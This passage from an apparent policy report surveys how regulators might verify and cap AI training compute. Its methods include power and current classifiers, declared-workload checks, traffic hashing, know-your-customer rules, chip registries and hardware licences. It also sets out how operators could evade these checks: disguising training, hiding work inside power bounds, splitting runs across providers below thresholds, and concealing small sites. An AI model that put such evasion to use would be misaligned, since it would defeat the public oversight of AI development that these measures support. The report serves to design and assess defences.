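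Their classifier was right about 98.2 per cent of 30-second stretches of recording. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. If these rates held for whole workloads, the provider with 10,000 workloads would still get about 306 false alarms with its 10 true ones. The classifier reports a probability, so its user can choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low threshold and tolerate more false alarms, and a provider to choose a higher one to protect its customers.

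Rahman and Tajdari also trained the classifier on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, where it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. A regulator might therefore not need a new classifier for every new chip. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

The greater weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say chips would need a protected way to read and sign the values, and that nobody should be able to replace the monitoring program. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects several of the same readings and could in principle supply them to such a classifier, although this use is an inference.

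Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an H200, so they did not have to rely on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The sensor took 10 million samples a second, but accuracy barely changed when they used only one sample in 256, so simpler equipment might be enough.

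They tested only one chip, and they chose settings that put at least one complete optimiser update in every training recording. Updates in a large run can be further apart. If each step in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B covered 16 million tokens, it would require about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take the 16,384 H100s about six seconds at 40 per cent utilisation. Some five-second recordings of such a run would contain no update. An auditor could record for longer, but would still need physical access to the machines, and fitting sensors to tens of thousands of chips would be a large job.

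### Checking a declaration against the current

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip was doing anything other than its declared work, whereas a classifier looks specifically for training. The verifier records the chip's supply current during each kind of permitted work and later raises an alarm if the current looks different, so the check can be set up without examples of hidden training.

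Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200, using a small model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to hide. In a continuous test it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

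The false-alarm figure is weak evidence because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. With no alarms in that half hour of inference, Kimpson can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 6.3 an hour. At that upper limit, a single chip would raise about 150 false alarms a day, and a cluster has thousands of chips.

The check also depends on a complete and honest set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm almost every time the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. Another gap in the recordings raised the alarm threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms during declared work either. An operator who manages to train a model during the recording can cause the same failure.

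Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors watch the reference being recorded and spread the recording over several sessions. When the reference came from four minutes of one session, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should also run known training on the chip to test whether the monitor detects it. The test must resemble the work an operator might hide, since a partly blinded monitor can still recognise ordinary training.

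An alarm shows that the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. Non-AI work set off the alarm almost continuously. The operator may also have forgotten to declare a program or had to change one, so Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation. A company that serves dozens of models would have to record every kind of work it does, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works in that case.

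### A meter for the whole site

A power meter at the entrance to a data centre is much easier to install than thousands of sensors. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular power cycle of training in the site's total power. The cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so their program followed it over time instead of looking for a fixed frequency. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the five-minute windows without the main training run.

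The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When it averaged over one second, the detection rate fell to 32 per cent. A billing meter that records consumption every half hour would be useless. The program also searched only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it might miss the six-second steps in the Llama example. A verifier could use longer stretches of data to search for slower cycles.

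A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at a site that runs only inference. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the number of false alarms by adding up the evidence from successive windows and raising an alarm only when the total is high enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms.

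All these results come from simulated data. The model of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference and have not checked it against a real data centre. Some inference also has a regular cycle, for example when a company processes documents in bulk or uses separate servers to read prompts. Data centres may also install batteries that smooth their power draw to protect the grid, and these can prevent a meter at the entrance from detecting the cycle. The verifier would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

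A site that is allowed to train small models but not large ones is a harder case. Small runs also produce power cycles, and the program cannot determine the size of the run that produced a cycle. To enforce a cap on training, a verifier would also need to know how much computation took place.

The total energy used might seem to provide this figure, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that it gives only a loose limit. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the verifier knows only the range of possible energy costs, the operator can do the declared work cheaply and use the energy it saves for hidden work. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the limit on hidden work is:

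hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier knows that each took between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An energy reading as high as 1.4 × 10¹³ joules would then be consistent with the declaration. If the declared operations used only 1.0 picojoule each, 4 × 10¹² joules of that could have gone to undeclared work. At 0.8 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 5 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, half as many as the operator declared, provided the chips had time to perform them.

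Kimpson and colleagues took these measurements on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. In the worst case, a verifier using power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a shorter format that runs faster. They also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of that capacity. Under the strictest conditions they considered, in which the verifier could rerun the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent. For a cluster that could perform 10²⁶ operations in the period, these figures are 1.16 × 10²⁶, 4.1 × 10²⁵ and 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

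### Fingerprinting the traffic

A verifier who reruns declared work needs to know that the operator has supplied the real inputs and outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes to establish this with devices on every cable between a cluster and the outside world, which would calculate a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data almost certainly produces a different hash, and the hash does not reveal the data.

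The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. In an audit, the verifier picks some of the hashes and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the declared work and checks whether it produces the recorded output, without showing the verifier the data. The operator cannot hide a record by substituting another, because the substitute would not match the hash.

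The verifier can check a small random sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the cluster handles. When only one in 10,000 is false, the chance drops to 27 per cent.

Fingerprinting is meant to stop an operator from secretly taking the results of hidden training out of the cluster. It would not prevent the training or detect it as it happens. Cankaya and colleagues also design the devices to remove messages hidden in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of data packets, since these could carry results out. Somebody still has to guard the building against secret cables and radios, and the operator has to store all the traffic that might come up in an audit. Rerunning AI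 work exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different outputs on the same input.

The proposal is only a design, so it has no accuracy figure to compare with the classifiers'. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A natural next step, inferred from the two papers, would be to combine the fingerprints with power measurements, since the fingerprints could supply genuine inputs for the reruns that tighten the power limit.

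### Disguised training

An operator can disguise a training run to look more like permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise against a classifier over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it recognised every run that used that disguise. Its detection rate averaged 92 per cent on kinds it had not seen, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the person designing the disguise could study the classifier. A regulator would have to keep its classifier secret and keep updating it with new examples.

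Disguising a training run usually wastes computing time. In the experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp, disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. In the power simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the verifier still caught 87 per cent of runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise, but most of the runs it missed would probably have escaped detection however long it watched. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

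This waste makes the count of compute more useful. A developer that needs 93 per cent more compute to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations has to perform 1.93 × 10²⁶, and the provider's records will include all of them. The developer might fool the classifier and still have to explain the compute it used. These penalties were measured on single chips and small models, though, and a developer with enough money and a strong motive might accept them.

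### Where reinforcement learning fits

Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from inference even when nobody is hiding anything, because the model generates its attempts at a task through inference. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. Inference therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every generated token, and 77 per cent if it trains on only one in ten.

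Generation's share of chip time can be much higher. Assuming utilisation is 10 per cent for generation and 35 per cent for training, generation takes 54 per cent of chip time if the developer trains on every generated token, and 92 per cent if it trains on one in ten. These figures are illustrative, and the proportions in a real run depend on the tasks and the software.

A developer can also generate attempts and train the model on separate chips. Suppose 15,000 chips generate attempts and 5,000 train the model. A classifier that examines each chip will correctly label three quarters of them as inference, even though all 20,000 are working on one training run. The European Commission's rules count the compute used to generate attempts as training compute, so an auditor who added up only the chips labelled as training would underreport the total.

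The experiments offer little help with this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded fine-tuning on existing text, as did Kimpson, and Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning among the main types of training they list. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* judged that classification was probably feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference, but it did not extend that judgement to the enhancement stage, in which it includes reinforcement learning.

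Traffic inside the cluster might be a clue, because the chips that generate attempts regularly need the model's latest parameters. Low outside traffic might be another, since the attempts need not go to customers. But a developer that tests a model or generates synthetic data also runs a lot of inference without customers. Hashes of outside traffic would reveal little, because the attempts can stay inside the cluster.

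The chips can perform the same calculation whether a model's answer goes to a customer or back into training, so power readings cannot distinguish the two uses. To count reinforcement learning correctly, a regulator would need records of how the developer used the model's outputs. The regulator could instead count everything a large cluster does, which would avoid classifying the work but would also count ordinary inference towards the limit.

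## Adding up use across accounts, providers and countries

A complete count of the work on one cluster still leaves out what the same developer does elsewhere. Limiting how much compute each account can use, or how much each cloud company can sell to one customer, doesn't limit how much a developer buys in total, because the developer can open a second account or rent from a second company.

Egan and Heim (2023) warn in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that customers could split their use of compute the way some bank customers split deposits. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in one day to the government, so some customers began to divide their deposits across accounts or days to keep each one below that amount. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in its own right.

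### Three bills below the line

Suppose a rule requires cloud companies to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer rents H100s from three companies, one after another or all at once. At 34 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the companies would record the following.

| Timing | Rented from each company | Operations at each company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 40,000 H100s for 30 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |
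| All at once | 15,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.18 × 10²⁶ |

Both totals are above the reporting threshold, but no company has to file a report. Warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would not be triggered either, because no company sees more than 39 per cent of it. If warnings were set at 10 per cent, a developer would need to use more than ten companies to avoid triggering one, but many more ordinary customers would also trigger them. Egan and Heim expected few customers to fall between these levels, since most use either far less than a frontier developer or about as much, but that would change if developers started to split their runs.

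Each company can also check how fast a customer's work is running, which shows how soon the customer could reach the threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, would set the speed limit so low that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, a three-year limit works out to about 3,100 H100s, so all three companies would notice the developer without exchanging any records. But nine companies, each renting out slightly less than that, could together supply enough compute to finish the run in about four months, so speeds also have to be added up across companies.

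### Establishing who the customer is

To add up a developer's use, somebody has to know which accounts belong to it. Egan and Heim propose that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks on anyone whose use approaches a threshold of total operations. The cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors, and check them against government registers. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If one person controls three customers with different names, the cloud company can then add their use together.

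Customers would also have to explain what the compute is for and name anyone they sublet it to. The cloud company would report customers who match a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money is unclear or they want far more compute than leading models normally need. It would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could order a company to stop serving a customer.

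Because shell companies can still hide a customer's owners, Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators carry out spot checks. They also draw a lesson about penalties from banking, where few banks filed the required reports when regulators weren't enforcing the rule, and reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

Governments have been slow to adopt such a scheme for compute. As of June 2026, nearly three years after Egan and Heim's proposal, American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

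Even perfect identity checks don't show how much compute a developer uses in total. A developer can rent from three companies under its own name, and each will know who it is but not that it also rents from the other two.

### Pooling the records

The remedies differ in who runs them and what they reveal. The last column is an inference from the data that each one uses.

| Remedy | Who runs it | What competitors could learn |
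|---|---|---|
| Verified identity and owners | Each provider, under government rules | Who owns the customer, if the provider is itself a competitor |
| Warnings at part of a threshold | Each provider, which alerts the regulator | Little, if only the regulator receives them |
| Checks on speed | Each provider | Nothing beyond the cluster size that the provider already knows |
| Records shared between providers | The providers | Which rivals serve a customer, and how much it rents |
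| Records sent to a central body | A regulator or international agency | Nothing, unless the records leak |
| Chip registry | A government or treaty body | The size of each owner's fleet, if the registry is public or leaks |

Seferis and Fist describe how a central body could add up the records. For each job, the cloud company estimates the total operations, the speed and the traffic between machines. It flags the job as possible training if any of these exceeds a set level. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest setting the level for total operations at 10²⁴, so that a job containing only a hundredth of a run that size is still flagged. The company reports the job under an identifier instead of the customer's name.

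The central body then adds up a customer's consecutive jobs, and any simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, it orders an inspection. In the example of the three companies, the central body would receive three reports under one identifier and see a total of at least 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting split runs is probably feasible, but they rely on assumptions and do not test the method on real customers. They assume, among other things, that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, which looks less safe now that NVIDIA's sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses are growing faster than its sales to hyperscalers. The method would also flag every large developer because it counts experiments as well as final runs, but there are few enough large developers for a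 regulator to inspect them all.

Cloud companies could instead compare their customer lists directly, using private set intersection. In a simple version, each company scrambles its customers' tax numbers with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer of both companies ends up with the same code on both lists. Neither company can read the other's remaining entries. The companies would then have to add up each shared customer's use. The comparison fails if a developer uses subsidiaries with different tax numbers, unless the companies have already traced the owners.

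Competitors that exchange information about customers may also break US antitrust law. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance or Congress to grant legal protection. They point out that antitrust authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cyber threats.

Sharing records across borders is harder because a regulator cannot order a foreign cloud company to hand them over. In banking, an intergovernmental body called the Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for compute. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle to their scheme is that it needs agreement between the United States, the EU and China.

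### Recognising small pieces

In June 2025, a study by the research organisation RAND used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine how cloud companies could detect large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes some of the results. One example is BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. That equals 58 separate runs of 10²² operations, each of which would occupy 344 H100s for a day at 34 per cent utilisation. Few cloud companies would find a run of that size unusual.

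RAND suggests measuring the share of a program's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. AI work consists mostly of such instructions, and their share should stay roughly the same however finely a job is split, so the measurement could help a company recognise a small job as AI work. But it doesn't show which jobs belong together, and a high share doesn't show that a job is training, because inference also consists mostly of these instructions.

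RAND also argues that know-your-customer checks need not depend on a compute threshold, only on data that reveal who the user is and what the user intends. In Egan and Heim's design, full checks begin only near the threshold, so none of the 58 runs would trigger them, because each would be far below it. RAND's approach is a useful correction, but it would require cloud companies to check many more customers.

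*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies two remaining gaps. Each company's billing records cover only its own business, and classifiers become less accurate when a developer spreads training across several companies.

### Training across distant sites

Training one model at several distant sites at once is normally impractical because the chips have to exchange results after every step. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are averaged. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make splitting a training run among cloud companies significantly more feasible, but says it is unclear how likely anyone is to try.

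Large companies could use long-distance training simply to get enough electricity. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in May 2026, cites a design with 23 large data centres, 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and 10 gigawatts of power. Its designers considered it technically feasible. The sites would draw an average of more than 400 megawatts each, making them too large to overlook, so a regulator would only have to recognise that they were working together.

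Small sites that communicate over the ordinary internet are harder to find. The MIRI paper simulates training across such sites and estimates that it costs about three times as much as training on one cluster when each site has a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The largest loss of efficiency comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned different things. Small sites also lack the memory for large models, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient.

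In the simulation, passing the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes $31 million of hardware, and passing 10²⁶ takes $3.8 billion. The model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be too small for that much training, so it would be only about as good as one that a single cluster could train efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Real runs are still much smaller. The largest published one, Covenant-72B, trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model using 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about one eightieth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. The simulation's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the paper extrapolates them to as many as 250 times more copies. It also assumes that a developer under a strict treaty would train for up to two years. The $31 million estimate therefore deserves more confidence than the $3.8 billion one.

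Seferis and Fist rely on traffic between sites to link simultaneous jobs. Whether observers could notice this traffic depends on how much data the sites exchange. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and training it in steps of 16 million tokens would take almost a million steps. Exchanging that much data at every step would add up to nearly 800 petabytes. Even a thousandth of that, about 800 terabytes, would be conspicuous in a cluster that should have little outside traffic. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the jobs hardly needed to communicate.

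The MIRI paper is more pessimistic about small sites. It finds that their traffic can fit within an average American household connection, and it rates monitoring internet traffic as almost useless against them. Limiting connection speeds would be more effective, since the simulated cost of 10²⁵ operations rises to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second, but the limit would have to apply to everyone's internet.

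### Counting chips instead of jobs

A chip registry records who owns each chip, where it is, and when it changes hands or goes out of use, so it does not depend on connecting jobs to each other. It tracks capacity rather than use, so it cannot show whether anyone has broken a cap. It is still useful because training across many small sites takes more chips than training on one cluster, which means there are more chips to account for.

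The registry would have to include nearly every AI chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), makers have sold about 20.2 million of them. A registry that missed 1 per cent would omit about 200,000 chips, and 200,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 17 days. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

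MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) discusses a registration rule in a treaty that MIRI has proposed to halt the development of superhuman AI. The original rule required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI now wants the rule to also cover clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because memory determines how large a model a small site can train.

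The April article estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secret training and require five times as many sites. The full paper, published a month later, keeps the fivefold increase in sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ operations. Under either estimate, secret training would still be possible.

More sites also mean more people who might report the project. If each site needs one technician, and each technician has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the 34 sites in the simulation for 10²⁵ operations give a 29 per cent chance of at least one report. Five times as many sites give an 82 per cent chance. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 4,700 sites even without the memory limit, so a report would be almost certain. The April article refers to tens of thousands of sites, which makes whistleblowers look more reliable for smaller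 runs than the later simulation suggests.

The full paper rates the main countermeasures as follows.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on connection speed | High | Low |
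| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

The location checks would need features that today's chips mostly lack. Inspections could start now, but they work best with a tip about where to look. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 100 kilowatts, whereas the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022.

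### Finding undeclared clusters

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate accounting for known data centres from finding hidden ones or scattered collections of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that these focus more on controlling monitored sites than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

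They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a dangerous cluster falls. Inspectors can monitor a known chip however small its site is, and a handful of factories make all the new ones. But the smaller a hidden site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
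| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

The estimate that satellites can find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from one study, whose classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Electricity records are less useful than the table might suggest, because cryptocurrency miners, factories and large hospitals also draw 10 megawatts around the clock.

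A site with 10,000 H100s would need 344 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 34 per cent utilisation. Satellite imagery therefore has a good chance of revealing a single site large enough to break a rule set at 10²⁶ operations within a year. A rule set at 10²⁵ is much harder to police, because 1,000 H100s could perform that many operations in the same time.

These estimates assume the owner does not try to hide the building. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 34 days.

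## Chips that meter their own use and stop when a licence runs out

A hidden data centre is less of a problem if its chips need regular permission to keep working. In offline licensing, a regulator gives each chip a licence for a fixed amount of use, and the chip stops or slows down when the licence runs out. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can deliver the licence on a memory stick.

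Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that manufacturers could add to already-sold chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.

### How a licence works

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so that licence would last about 6.4 days.

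The regulator signs each licence file with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If the owner changes anything in the file, the signature no longer matches and the chip rejects it.

| Step | What happens | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number | The regulator knows who really has the chip |
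| Signing | The regulator signs a licence for that chip | Nobody else has the private key |
| Start-up | The chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware | The signed firmware has no serious flaws, and the chip rejects older versions |
| Checking | The chip checks the signature, both numbers and the allowance | The owner cannot change the identity number or erase the record of used licences |
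| Counting | The chip subtracts clock cycles from the allowance | The owner cannot slow down or disconnect the meter |
| Expiry | The chip stops until it receives another licence | The owner cannot disable the part that stops it |

The chip has to reject older firmware because its owner could otherwise reinstall a version from before licensing began. It therefore stores the number of the oldest acceptable version in a counter that can only increase. Petrie infers from an NVIDIA product brief that the H100 already has this protection.

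The same kind of memory could record which licences the chip has used, but it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence takes one bit and 100 are free, 6.4-day licences would use them up in about 21 months. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could create a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. Old signatures couldn't be reused, but the chip would need a new one every time it started.

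Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because comparing several clocks on one chip may reveal tampering. The number of operations in a cycle depends on utilisation and number format, so this licence limits chip time, as a budget in accelerator-hours does. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, would take 38,000 H100s. Each chip would need 14 licences, or about 530,000 in total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers. Counting operations would directly limit the total number a run could use.

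An expired licence could slow a chip instead of stopping it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2024 RAND report describes a scheme in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the 90-day run would take almost 25 years. The RAND report compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that restricts some features of Intel's processors until the customer activates them.

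### Compared with a limit in the scheduler

A cluster's owner can extend a scheduler's time limit with one command, but needs the regulator's signature to extend a chip's licence. Dividing a run into 90 jobs doesn't get around the chip's limit, because the chip counts cycles whichever job is running. Moving the chips to another country doesn't get around it either, unless the regulator keeps renewing their licences.

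A scheduler has one advantage over chip licences, because it records which account and job used the chips. A licence applies to a chip, whatever model it runs. If a regulator licenses 38,000 chips to serve a chatbot, the developer can use them for training instead. To cap a training run, the regulator would have to add up the licences of every chip that could take part, and that total would also include compute used for experiments and inference.

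Licensing also does not let the regulator stop a chip on command. If the regulator discovers a danger, it has to wait until the chips have used up their licences. Suppose each of the 38,000 H100s has just started one licence and stored a second. At 34 per cent utilisation, they can still perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in total, more than the EU threshold. Spare licences protect honest owners from interruptions, but they also let owners build up a stock in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests requiring chips to attest that they have used their earlier licences before the regulator grants more.

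### Meters, links and guarantee processors

Several other designs would put a meter or a limit in the hardware. They differ in what they restrict.

| Design | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Licence in clock cycles | Duration, as time on each chip |
| Licence in operations | Total, for each chip |
| Metering with attestation | Nothing by itself, but it measures the total |
| Limits on high-speed links | Scale |
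| Approval by several parties | Whatever the approved licence or run specifies |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Duration, total or scale, depending on the rules |

Metering with attestation means that the chip counts its operations and signs the total, which a regulator compares with the developer's report. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and an operator can reach them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore describes them as the weakest kind of meter against a dishonest owner, though good enough for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

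*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a meter that is harder to bypass, made of thousands of small circuits scattered across the chip. Each circuit has its own allowance and controls a piece of logic that the chip cannot work without. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the design would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. According to the taxonomy, 40,000 transistors may be too few to include protection against physical attacks. Even if each circuit needed three times as many, the circuits would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip, so designing the protection is probably harder than finding room for it.

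Limits on the links between chips are meant to stop an owner from combining many chips into a cluster for frontier training. The US export-control agency BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second between a chip and anything outside its approved group, or pod. That is about a hundredth of what a Blackwell Ultra chip can send to other racks.

If the limit applied to each chip, a pod of 72 chips would need at least 11 seconds to send a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, compared with about a tenth of a second today. That would badly slow training that exchanges results every few seconds, but would have far less effect on training that exchanges them rarely. The training run for INTELLECT-1, which was spread across several continents, exchanged results once every 38 minutes, and 11 seconds is about 0.5 per cent of that. Limits on links would also not stop a permitted pod from running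 for years.

Chips could require signatures from several governments or regulators before a training run starts or a licence takes effect, much like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Suppose three regulators hold one key each, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unable to sign in a given week. If the chips require all three signatures, they go without a licence in 14 per cent of weeks. If any two are enough, they go without one in less than 1 per cent of weeks, and a thief still has to steal two keys. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers would have to decide who signs and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

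*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes the most general design, called flexHEG. A second, simpler processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read all data and instructions going in and out, encrypt and sign what leaves, and enforce a set of rules. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory, and can erase their secret keys or permanently disable the chip if someone breaks in.

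The guarantee processor could count operations towards a total, require a licence that expires, or restrict which other chips its chip may work with. It could also produce evidence for a regulator, such as hashes of the training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers building the processor into new accelerators, retrofitting existing ones, and changing only firmware or software.

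Speed is one unsolved problem. On a Blackwell Ultra, the guarantee processor would have to handle about 0.9 terabytes a second without holding up the chip, and no published work has measured how much this would reduce performance. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

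In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorted 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each one's readiness on a four-point scale:

- **Ready:** working prototypes or products exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.
- **Needs research:** it is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- **Speculative:** it is only a concept.

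One author assigned the ratings from their own reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The last column of the table is inferred from the descriptions of the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Rating | What the chips need |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | |
| Cloud records and bills | Ready | Nothing |
| Workload classification | Ready with honest operators; near-term against evasion | Nothing |
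| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | Nothing |
| Power monitoring | Ready as a rough check; near-term for identifying AI | Nothing |
| On-chip metering | Needs research | Firmware for a weak version, new chips for a strong one |
| Location tracking | Near-term in software; hardware version needs research | Software now, new chips for a strong version |
| Chip registry | Near-term; trade-data analysis is ready | Nothing |
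| **Verification** | | |
| Attestation of workloads | Needs research | Some features exist, but large clusters need more |
| Proof of training | Needs research | Firmware or software |
| FlexHEG claims | Needs research | New or retrofitted hardware |
| Attestation with renewable licences | Near-term on existing security features; strong version needs research | Firmware, then new chips |
| Approval by several parties | Speculative | Firmware or new chips |
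| Physical inspection | Ready | Nothing |
| **Enforcement** | | |
| Refusing cloud access | Ready | Nothing |
| Limits on links | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on it | New chips |
| Embedded off-switches | Needs research | New chips |
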